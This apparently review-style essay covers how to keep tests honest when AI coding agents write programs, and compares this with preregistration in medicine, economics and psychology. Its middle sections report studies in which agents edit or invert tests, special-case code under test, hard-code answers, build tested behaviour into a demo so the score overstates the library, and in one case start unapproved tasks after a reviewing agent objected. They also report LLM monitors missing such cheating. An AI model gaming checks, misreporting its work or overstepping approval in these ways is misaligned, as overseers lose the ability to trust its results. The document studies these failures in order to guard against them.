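People often don't know what they want before they see a solution, but committing early assumes that they do. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues named this problem *criteria drift*, in which people need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading the outputs changes their criteria. Suppose the shop's owner sees a receipt for an order of 52 with a coupon that brings it down to 47. The program has waived the shipping charge, and the owner realizes that the rule didn't specify whether the total counts before or after discounts, because the question had not come up.

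Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, heard similar accounts from programmers. In spec-driven development, people and agents write a specification, usually in ordinary language, and an agent then builds the software from it. Some of the 21 practitioners they interviewed said that writing a specification, or correcting an agent's draft, helped them work out what they wanted. But their intentions kept developing as they built, and some who had only a vague idea made a prototype first. A specification that nobody may change would stop them from using what they learned while building.

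Knowledge of the code can also improve a check. The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues suggested that models that have read a program often choose inputs that better trigger its faults. *TestSuiteBench* offers weaker evidence for the same point. Opus, whose suites were the strictest, tried to build a working program while writing tests for 149 of the 165 applications, without being told to. This may not explain its success, since Sol did so for only four applications and its suites still rejected more mutants than those of DeepSeek, which did so for 58.

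Neither objection requires changing the rule silently. The owner can change it to "50 or more after discounts" and record the old and new wording, the reason, and that the change came after seeing the program's output. Scientists have a similar duty to disclose departures from a preregistered plan. Someone who has not seen the code can then write a new test in which an order of 52 with a coupon for 5 is charged for shipping. If the owner had instead adopted whatever the program did, the new rule would have come from the solution, and a test based on it would be self-confirming. A written record cannot prevent this, but it lets others see that it may have happened.

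A team can similarly use knowledge of the code by having different people choose the inputs and write the expected answers. A developer who has read the program can suggest orders that test a fragile-looking discount calculation, while someone who has seen only the rule writes down the correct charges. In principle, this gives the test better inputs while keeping the program's answers out of it. None of the experiments described so far tried this arrangement.

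A check also needs to be tested again after every change, since a correction can introduce new errors. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined the records of nine pieces of work they had done with Claude Code, in which a separate agent reviewed each specification and plan. In three projects, the agent did 30 repeat reviews of revised documents after its previous review had found no defect serious enough to block the work. Six of these repeat reviews found such a defect. The revisions may have introduced these defects, or the earlier reviews may have missed them.

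First drafts needed correction even more often. The reviewer reported blocking defects in the first version of all four specifications for which Abdo and Brom had reports, and of all four task lists. Common complaints included acceptance criteria that depended on opinion and verification steps that couldn't be run as written. The sample is tiny, and the researchers could not say how many of these complaints were justified. Cuadron and Gupta had a similar difficulty with a larger sample. They asked models from three different families whether each of 6,688 specifications contained everything needed to pass the hidden tests. All three models accepted only 74.6% of the specifications in the first round, even though the model that wrote them had worked from those tests.

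### How specifications change in real projects

Many specifications never change after their first version. Agarwal and colleagues collected 36,890 specification files from 266 active public repositories and found that 81.5% had a single recorded commit, or saved version. This figure understates how often specifications are revised, because the history they retrieved restarts when a file moves, and OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, moves the record of every completed change. In some projects, developers also write a new file for each change and never intend to update the old one. Still, most of the people interviewed said their code and specifications had stopped matching.

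The drift happened either because the agent departed from the specification while building or because a later change to the code left the specification out of date. Suppose a specification requires the program to log users out after 30 minutes, but the program waits 60. The agent may have made a mistake, or the team may have decided on 60 and forgotten to update the text. A test based on the specification will fail in both cases, and only someone who knows what the team decided can say whether to correct the code or the test. A visible record of amendments would usually settle the question.

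The student teams had stricter rules. They had to commit each specification before the code it described and write a new dated file whenever they changed direction. Pinto and colleagues found 277 specifications, 14% of which were committed together with their code. Students or their agents edited 12% after the first code for them had appeared, and only one specification explicitly replaced an earlier one. The assignment lasted a week, so the teams had little time to change their minds. They may also have missed reasons to revise, because 69% of the specifications came from agents and the students had read a median of only 30% of the generated code.

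One team wrote its specifications afterwards and rewrote the project's history so that the specifications seemed to come first. Three of the files were dated before the project existed. GitHub keeps its own log of such rewrites, and the researchers used it to recover the original history, which contained no specifications.

Even an approval step may not keep changes visible. The workflow that Abdo and Brom studied required a person to approve the task list before work began but had no rule for changing it later. The agents in charge amended it anyway. In most cases, the researchers approved the numbered amendments. In one case, an agent revising a book asked whether to replace some figures, took an ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them. Within two minutes, the agent in charge edited the tasks and started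 them without asking again. The researchers later ordered it to undo the work.

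## Locking, hiding and separating the checks

Writing a check first binds nobody who can edit it later. An agent with write access to the shop's tests can change a correct expected answer until its faulty program passes. A team can make the tests read-only, hide some of them, or have someone else write them, and each of these prevents a different failure:

| Protection | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
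|---|---|---|
| Tests are read-only | The agent changes an expected answer to match its code | The agent writes code that works only on the tested cases |
| Some tests are hidden | The agent fits its code to those cases | The agent can't learn from those tests or object to them |
| Someone else writes the tests | The agent copies expected answers from its own code | The other author misreads the specification in the same way |

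A wrong expected answer can survive all three.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents break the rules to pass tests, using tasks whose tests contradict the specification. The researchers took 103 hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and had an LLM alter the tests in two ways. A *one-off* change replaces one expected answer with a wrong one, so the shop's test for an order of 50 would expect a charge. A *conflicting* change keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory copy, so the same order would have to both ship free and incur a charge. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the developers' own fix and on the unrepaired code, and dropped any task where either passed.

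The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An agent that obeys can't pass, so the researchers call the pass rate a *cheating rate*. By default, agents could read and edit the tests and try again after a failure. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. GPT-5's rate on the one-off puzzles was 2.9%.

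Not all of this cheating was deceptive. In one example from *ImpossibleBench*, Sonnet 3.7 worked out that a test made no sense, reversed the test's assertion, and said so in its final summary. The agent broke an explicit instruction, but its correction was right and anyone who read the summary could have reviewed it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) calls such corrections arguably desirable. The cheating rate therefore includes corrections that the agent disclosed as well as undisclosed tampering.

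### What read-only and hidden tests changed

Zhong and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench experiment with read-only tests and with hidden ones. Read-only access helped most with models that cheated mainly by editing tests, such as Opus 4.1. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79% of the cheating runs that the researchers classified on the conflicting tasks. GPT-5 and o3 also often wrote code that behaved differently under test, which locking the test file does not prevent.

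A lock would not have stopped Opus 4.1 on one Django issue either. The agent first wrote a correct fix that preferred a new setting over a deprecated one. After the altered test failed, it reversed the preference and justified the change as backward compatibility. An LLM monitoring for cheating accepted the explanation.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss. Hiding the tests removes the opportunity to cheat, since an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. The near-zero rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent would cheat if it could see the tests.

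### Stricter instructions and a way to object

Instructions can also reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts, all forbidding edits to the tests, on the conflicting puzzles. The loosest instruction was to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and the strictest was to stop if a test contradicted the specification. Stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%, with no significant effect on ordinary puzzles. The effect was much smaller on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

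Letting agents end the attempt by asking for human help worked better for some models. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the share of ordinary tasks solved from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

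*Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of offensive cybersecurity tasks, likewise found that instructions against cheating had almost no downside but did not eliminate it. Models responded very differently to these instructions, so a team can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

### Newer models and notes from earlier sessions

More recent models cheat less on these tasks. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) ran 348 of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with the benchmark's anti-cheating prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated 28–30% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 cheated 18% of the time. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the agents had a different limit on run length. On a separate set of impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time without a warning and 20.0% with one,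 compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for the older Opus 4.6, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published evaluation.

These lower rates can depend on what is in the agent's memory. In *The Memory Trap*, agents first did ten maintenance jobs and kept notes. In each job the code was right and the test was out of date, so the proper repair was to update the test. With those notes loaded, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%. The rate rose by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, and barely changed for Fable 5.

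The researchers also reversed the situation, giving agents 50 cases in which a safeguard was broken, its code was locked, and the test was right. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. In 82% of runs with notes, Sonnet 5 left a test that no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% of runs without notes. Across the five models, 79% of the spoiled tests kept the same input but now expected the faulty output, so they would fail if the safeguard were fixed.

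None of these runs deleted a test or an assertion, so a reviewer who looked only for missing tests would not have noticed the edits. Read-only test files would have prevented them.

### Fitting code to tests that nobody changes

An agent that can't edit a test can still write code that handles only the cases in it. Zhao and colleagues measured this in *SpecBench*, the source of the lookup-table compiler described earlier. Its 30 tasks range from a parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has, on average, 59 visible tests that try features one at a time and 93 held-out tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification says that users will combine features, and the reference solution passes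 both sets of tests.

The researchers measured the gap by subtracting the held-out pass rate from the visible one. Agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests in most settings, but often much lower on the held-out ones. For Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three procedures for choosing which draft to develop further. Weaker models had larger gaps, and longer searches did not reliably close them.

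The worst gaps occurred on large programs. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. The 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, or roughly 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. However, size alone poorly predicts the gap in any single run (R² = 0.21).

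Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. Combining features is harder than building them separately, so an agent that honestly tried to build a database and got the interactions wrong would also show a gap. To find out how much of the gap comes from fitting the code to the visible tests, the researchers would need to compare these runs with runs where the agent had only the specification. Whatever the agent's motives, the gap shows how far good test results can overstate a program's quality.

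### A perfect score without the requested library

Hiding the source of a test doesn't stop an agent from working towards its result. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave agents a working data table for web pages, built with the React framework, and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The original program served as the specification. The researchers had 222 tests that compared the new table's behavior with the original's. GitHub's Copilot agent did the task three times under each condition with Claude Opus 4.7 and three times with GPT-5.5:

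| Condition | Tests passed, Opus 4.7 | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 | Runs with part of the library unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests available, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests available, with looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Agents with access could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The tests operated the table through a demo page, which the agents built themselves. In seven of the 12 runs with access, the agent put some of the tested behavior directly into the demo and either left the matching part of the library unused or never wrote it. One GPT-5.5 run produced no library. In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and it produced a real but incomplete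 library like those in the first condition.

Ma and colleagues disabled parts of a library and reran the tests to confirm that those parts were unused. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed. In an Opus run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

The tests were correct and the agents had not tampered with them, so the researchers do not call this reward hacking. It fits the broader definition used here, though, because the agents scored well without delivering what the score was supposed to measure. The tests covered how the table behaved but not where the code that produced that behavior was located. A check that disables each part of the library and requires some tests to fail would have covered this.

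Opus used its library in all three runs with the warning, but in only one of three without it. The looser instructions left out other guidance as well as the warning, so the warning may not explain the difference. The experiment also used only one task, and three runs per model and condition are too few to establish how well the warning works.

### What a small held-out set can detect

An agent has much less information it could use to game hidden tests if it gets no results from them while it works. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues studied how well a small set of such tests detects reward hacking. They gave three commercial coding agents with 2025 models (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where they could edit every file. They secretly held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem.

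Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. On review, seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics (partial solutions that worked on many typical inputs). The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Each honest attempt failed only one held-out test. A held-out failure is a reason to inspect a solution, but not proof of cheating.

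The held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed all the tests because the benchmark covered too narrow a range of inputs. Some solutions with stored answers failed even the visible tests, so comparing results on the two sets could not identify them. But on the 145 problems whose tests accepted every valid answer, no solution with stored answers passed all the held-out tests.

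A short calculation helps explain this pattern. If a shortcut gives wrong answers on a share *f* of inputs, and someone picks *m* held-out inputs at random, then:

chance of catching the shortcut = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

Held-out tests catch stored answers more reliably than flawed heuristics, because stored answers usually fail on new inputs while a heuristic may fail only occasionally. With ten held-out tests, a program that fails on 90% of new inputs is almost certain to fail at least one, but a heuristic that fails on 5% has a 60% chance of passing all ten. This assumes that the held-out inputs represent everything the program must handle. A random part of a weak test suite is likely to have the same gaps as the rest. The held-out tests in *SpecBench* were designed to do something the visible ones did not, which may be more useful than holding back more tests of the same kind.

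In *EvilGenie*, having another LLM read the finished code worked better than held-out tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and missed no known hacks. But these programs were short, and on the larger SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, LLM monitors missed 35% to 58% of the cheating.

Hidden tests can also leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a music task whose hidden tests check four vocal ranges that the instructions never mention. When researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges, which suggests that hidden requirements from the benchmark had reached it during training. New tests written for a private project are less likely to leak this way than those in a public benchmark, as long as the team keeps them out of later training data.

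### A separate author or a separate session

In the earlier fault-detection model, giving only the specification to a new session of the same AI model removes *k*, the chance of copying the code's answer, but not *s*, the chance of sharing the misreading behind the fault.

A different person or model may read the specification correctly. In the earlier example, *r* and *s* are both 0.5, and tests from a new session catch 25% of faults. Tests by a different author who shares only a quarter of the misreadings (*s* = 0.25) would catch 37.5%, but the figure stays at 25% if that author shares all the misreadings the same model would repeat. These values of *s* are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much *s* falls when a different model writes the tests.

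Different models may have many of the same blind spots. In *TestSuiteBench*, the combined test suites of three models caught only slightly more mutants than the best model's suites alone. But the misses seem to come mostly from untested inputs, so they are weak evidence about whether models misread a specification in the same way.

*Building to the Test* comes closest to comparing an agent's own tests with someone else's. Without the researchers' tests, the agents relied on unit tests they had written themselves, and their libraries lacked 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviors. One agent considered testing its work in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough. Agents that ran the researchers' tests missed at most one behavior. But these tests were also more thorough and gave detailed feedback, so the improvement can't be credited to separate authorship alone.

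Opus also wrote no test files of its own in the six runs where the researchers' tests were available, compared with 10 or 11 in each run without them. A team that wants both kinds of tests may have to ask the agent explicitly to write its own.

The source of the expected answers may matter more than who writes them down. Ma and colleagues took theirs from a working program, so no test author had to interpret a written rule. If the shop were replacing a trusted old checkout, the old program could supply the correct charge for an order of 50. Most new features have no such program, so a second author still has to interpret the specification.

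A new session also has to start without old notes. In *The Memory Trap*, a habit of changing tests persisted into later sessions through notes. A note such as "shipping is free above 50" could presumably pass on a misreading in the same way, even if the new session couldn't see the code.

### What the protections cost

Hiding the tests gives the agent less to learn from. When tests were hidden, agents in *ImpossibleBench* solved fewer ordinary tasks, and those in *Building to the Test* delivered less of the required behavior. One compromise is to show the agent a few examples of each rule and keep other cases hidden. If a hidden test fails, the team can reveal it to help with the repair, but should then replace it, because a revealed test no longer measures how the program does on unseen cases.

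Protecting a wrong test can do more harm than leaving it editable. On nine of the *EvilGenie* problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145, and Gemini CLI on two of the nine and none of the 145. The sample is tiny, but the difference makes sense because an honest solution had almost no chance of passing on some of the nine problems.

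If an incorrect test is hidden, the agent can't fit its code to the test or point out the mistake. As calculated earlier, a 2% error rate per test would make a suite of ten reject about 18% of correct programs. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents usually left correct code working after an unexplained rejection, so these false rejections are more likely to waste repair effort and get good work thrown away than to break the code. Whoever holds the hidden tests therefore needs to check each failure against the specification before rejecting the program. If the agent can see a test but can't edit it, it needs a way to report that the test is wrong, such as the request for human help that Zhong and colleagues offered.

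## Preregistration in science as a test of the same idea

A scientist who sees the data before deciding how to analyze them can pick an analysis that supports a favorite conclusion, much as a tester who has read the code can copy its answer into the test. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis, with a date others can verify, before they collect or look at the data. Medicine, economics and psychology have used it long enough that studies with and without it can be compared. Registration alone seems to change little. Detailed plans and outside review have better results, though the evidence for them is still confounded.

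### How a late choice of analysis creates false positives

Suppose the shop's owner wants to know whether free shipping changes what customers do. For a month, the owner gives a random half of the customers free shipping on every order, then compares the two halves on ten measures, such as the number of orders, the average order value and the share of goods returned. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

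If free shipping has no effect at all, each comparison still has a 5% chance of a false positive. For ten independent comparisons:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

An owner who looks at all ten and reports only a significant one will therefore report a false discovery 40% of the time. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but researchers often have more than ten options because every decision about whom to exclude or when to stop collecting data adds another.

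Trying analyses until one is significant is called *p-hacking*. Presenting a pattern found in the data as if it had been predicted is called *HARKing*, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Researchers can do both without intending to deceive. With HARKing, the same data supply the prediction and the evidence for it, so the test can't fail, just as a test copied from faulty code can't fail on that code.

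Committing to one measure in advance brings the chance of a false positive from 40% back down to 5%. The owner could also report all ten comparisons and use a stricter threshold of 0.5% for each, which keeps the overall chance at about 5%. Readers can make that correction themselves, but only if they know about all ten, so a late choice does much less harm if the owner discloses it.

### Registrations, plans and registered reports

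People use "preregistration" for commitments of very different strength:

| Form | What researchers fix in advance | Who usually checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | That the study exists and what it will mainly measure, sometimes in vague terms | Nobody |
| Pre-analysis plan | The hypotheses, measures, exclusions and statistical methods | Nobody |
| Registered report | A full plan, revised after peer review | Reviewers, before the study begins and after it ends |

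In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues describe how a registered report works. Researchers submit their introduction and methods to a journal before they collect or analyze any data. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers do what they proposed. Reviewers later compare the finished article with the plan.

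### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

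The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main one. If researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the data, 12 to 14 of the trials (48–56%) could have reported success, which is close to the earlier 57%.

Because the registered trials are exactly those after 2000, other changes around that time could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute also became more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

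A rough sorting of their published list of trials shows a similar drop among those that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from 7 successes in 14 trials to 1 in 21. This suggests that the overall drop isn't only due to earlier trials more often measuring something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which may be easier to improve than survival. The funding dates, however, weaken the case for registration. Twelve of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so researchers probably registered most of these partway through the trial, which committed them before they published but after they had started.

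### Detailed plans and bare registrations in economics

In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before they ended, and 44 of those registrations included a pre-analysis plan.

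If researchers p-hack, or journals prefer significant results, too many published results should fall just on the significant side of the 5% threshold. Brodeur and colleagues therefore looked at results close to the threshold on either side. Registration alone made no detectable difference to the share that were significant. Among registered trials, though, the share was about 10 percentage points lower when there was a plan. A second method estimated how much more likely journals were to publish a significant result than an insignificant one:

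| Trials | Chance of publication for a significant result, relative to an insignificant one |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered, with a plan | 1.38 |
| Preregistered, without a plan | 2.09 |

Part of the gap between the last two rows arises because registered trials without a plan did worse than unregistered trials, so not all of it can be read as a benefit of plans. In the analysis of results near the threshold, trials with a plan did significantly better than registered trials without one, but not significantly better than unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the kinds of researchers who register may explain this. Registering without a plan may, for example, attract people who want to appear rigorous. Brodeur and colleagues did not preregister this part of their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

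Many of the registrations were too vague to constrain anyone, like a specification that accepts every program. Some listed "health outcomes", which could mean almost anything, rather than, for example, the number of cardiac arrests. About a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration had not mentioned. Vague registrations covered slightly more of the published results than specific ones did (74% against 68%), because a vague description fits more results.

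### What psychologists found

Several comparisons in psychology count how often studies found what they predicted. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 standard articles, using the first hypothesis in each. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left out registered reports to study ordinary preregistration on its own. They paired 193 preregistered studies with studies on similar topics from the same year, and counted all the hypotheses they could find. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies linking brain measurements to psychological traits and recorded whether each found at least one significant association.

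In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) studied a registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and ask for changes to nearly all of them. Researchers can't edit or withdraw a plan once testing begins, so it works like a read-only test.

| Comparison | Form of commitment | Positive results with it | Positive results without it |
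|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered report | 44% | 96% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration | 69% | 68% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | Ordinary preregistration | 81% | 97% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Reviewed and locked plan | 16% | 47% |

The gap for registered reports is large, but the format changes two things at once. It stops researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data, and it stops journals from rejecting studies for disappointing results. The second change alone could explain the gap. Suppose 44 of every 100 studies find a positive result without any p-hacking, and all 44 are published. If only one in 30 of the other 56 is published, about 96% of published results will be positive.

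*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) makes the related objection that journals could, without preregistration, hide a finished study's results from reviewers until deciding whether to publish it. If so, the benefits of reviewing studies blind to their results should not be credited to the preregistered plan.

Authors may also choose the registered report format when they doubt the hypothesis. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, for instance, but that explains little of the gap. In the preprint of *An excess of positive results*, Scheel and colleagues left out direct replications, and half of the remaining registered reports were still negative. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports to two standard articles and again found fewer supported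 hypotheses in the registered reports. Matching can't remove differences in the authors' reasons for choosing the format, and O'Mahony leaves the cause open.

The result for ordinary preregistration does not clearly show that it has no effect, because van den Akker and colleagues counted results differently in the two groups. In the preregistered studies, they counted the results that matched a registered hypothesis, but in the others they had to count nearly every result, including some that may never have been meant as a test. This probably explains why only 68% of the results in the studies that weren't preregistered were positive, when earlier studies of ordinary articles had mostly found between 79% and 96%, and it could hide a real difference. The preregistered studies also had larger samples (a median of 216 participants against 116), which makes true effects easier to detect, although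 adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

Other evidence on ordinary preregistration is more favorable but limited. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found much smaller effects in preregistered studies than in others. The average effect was similar for the 16 registered reports and the 73 ordinary preregistrations, so results-blind review is probably not the whole explanation. Only 26 of the 515 brain studies were preregistered, and five of those found nothing significant, so different results in a few studies would change the percentage a good deal.

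Parapsychology is an unusually informative case because most scientists think psychic powers don't exist. In other fields, a lower share of positive results is ambiguous, since some of the missing positives might have been true, just as a test suite that rejects many programs may be rejecting good ones. If psychic powers don't exist, every positive result is false, and a sound test at the 5% level should produce one about 5% of the time. The studies without preregistration produced nine times as many. With reviewed and locked plans, the share was 16%, which removes about three quarters of the excess but is still about three times the expected rate. Wiseman and Watt point out that preregistration doesn't fix other flaws, such as participants picking up the answer through their ordinary senses. Their comparison is also limited because researchers chose whether to register, 15 of the 53 registered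 confirmatory studies had no results to include, and Watt helped to found the registry.

### Plans that nobody enforces

Wiseman and Watt argue that registries reduce bad practice only when somebody scrutinizes the plans and nobody can hide them. They base this partly on the contrast with van den Akker's result, but that contrast is only suggestive because it compares different fields. Audits of medical trials give more direct evidence of what happens without enforcement.

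Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in a six-week period in 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those in the pre-trial protocol or registry entry. They counted disclosed changes as correct reporting, so the audit measured only undisclosed ones. Fifty-eight of the trials (87%) had at least one undisclosed change. The articles left out or demoted about a quarter of the planned main outcomes and added 365 undeclared new outcomes.

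An undisclosed change doesn't prove that anyone was trying to get a significant result. But Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Eight of the reviewed studies reported the direction of the changes, which favored significant results in half of the trials.

All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to disclose such changes. The team sent them a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Some editors defended the practice, and one journal replied that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report. A public record had made the changes visible, but that had little effect when the people who could enforce the plan did not want to.

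One embarrassing case involves a paper about preregistration itself. Protzko and colleagues used preregistration and other recommended practices to test 16 new findings from psychology and related fields, and reported that 86% of the effects replicated. *Registered report: Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration* cited the paper as evidence that such practices can greatly increase replication. In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted it. The retraction notice, quoted by Jessica (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, lists a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the article had said they were preregistered. The notice also states that the authors had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

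The retraction removes what had looked like strong evidence for preregistration, but it doesn't show that preregistration fails. It also shows that enforcement can take a lot of work. Two critics had to compare the article with the project's files, and the journal then investigated for more than seven months.

Researchers can also change a preregistered plan properly. In their study of matched pairs, van den Akker and colleagues realized after preregistering that some of the hypotheses predicted *no* effect, which made the planned comparison unfair. They dropped those hypotheses, explained why, and reported the results with and without them, which were almost identical. Like the shop owner who discovers a gap in the shipping rule after seeing a receipt, they learned from the work and recorded what they changed.

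### A good plan for a bad study

Critics also object that a plan can't fix a weak theory or a badly designed study. Suppose the shop's owner had given everyone free shipping in December and compared sales with November. The owner could file a plan in October and follow it exactly, but the comparison would still mix the effect of free shipping with that of holiday shopping. Jessica, who reviewed the Protzko paper during the journal's investigation, warns researchers not to expect preregistration to make their results solid science.

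Defenders reply that preregistration is a tool for one specific problem and shouldn't be expected to do more. A commenter on Jessica's post adds that it also helps indirectly, because researchers have less reason to run sloppy studies if they can no longer get impressive results from them by choosing the analysis late.

The reply is fair, but it amounts to conceding that a preregistration badge is weak evidence of a study's quality. Registered reports address more of the criticism, because a reviewer who sees the December plan in October can point out the problem while there is still time to fix it. Writing a plan may also lead researchers to think harder about design. In the matched pairs, 55% of the preregistered studies based their sample size on a calculation of how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others, but this may be because more careful researchers are more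 likely to preregister.

### How far the comparison with programming goes

Scientists' experience with preregistration supports making tests specific when they are written in advance. "Handles shipping correctly" is about as vague for a program as "health outcomes" is for a trial, while "an order of 50 ships free" leaves no room to reinterpret the result. That experience also supports having someone other than the author compare the final check with the original, and recording changes openly instead of forbidding them.

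Enforcement should be much faster in software. Goldacre's team needed between one and seven hours to audit each trial, because they had to match outcomes described in different words. A computer can compare two versions of a test file, or rerun the original tests, in seconds. A person still has to judge whether a change was justified, but doesn't have to search for it.

The comparison no longer holds once the check is fixed, because a data set is not built to satisfy the analysis. After the owner commits to comparing average orders, the customers don't adjust their shopping to make the plan succeed. But a coding agent can read a test and write a program that passes it and does little else, as the agent with the lookup table did. Programmers also normally revise a program until it passes, whereas a scientist who kept collecting data until the planned test came out positive would be p-hacking.

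Preregistration therefore provides evidence about the first problem described at the start, fitting the check to the output, but almost none about the second, fitting the output to the check. Researchers have some influence over their data, for example by deciding whom to exclude, and medical trials often guard against bias by not telling the people who measure the outcomes which treatment each patient received. But that influence is small compared with an agent's control over every line of its program.

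## Training a model that writes both the tests and the solution

A coding agent can fit its program to a test within a single task. Training adds a slower problem because it also changes how the model writes tests. If a model earns a reward whenever its programs pass its own tests, it can raise its score by writing better programs or easier tests. Writing each test before the program prevents the model from copying that program's answers into the test, but the model can still raise its score by making the tests easy.

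### How training rewards a test

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model's reward comes from an automatic check. Most of the systems below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

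Good tests for programming tasks are scarce. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-A1* that even carefully prepared benchmarks typically have only three to five per question. Researchers have therefore begun to train models to write tests as well as solutions. In the simplest arrangement, a single model writes solutions when given one prompt (as the *coder*) and tests when given another (as the *tester*). The two roles share weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so what the model learns in one role affects the other.

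### Why tests written first can still become easier

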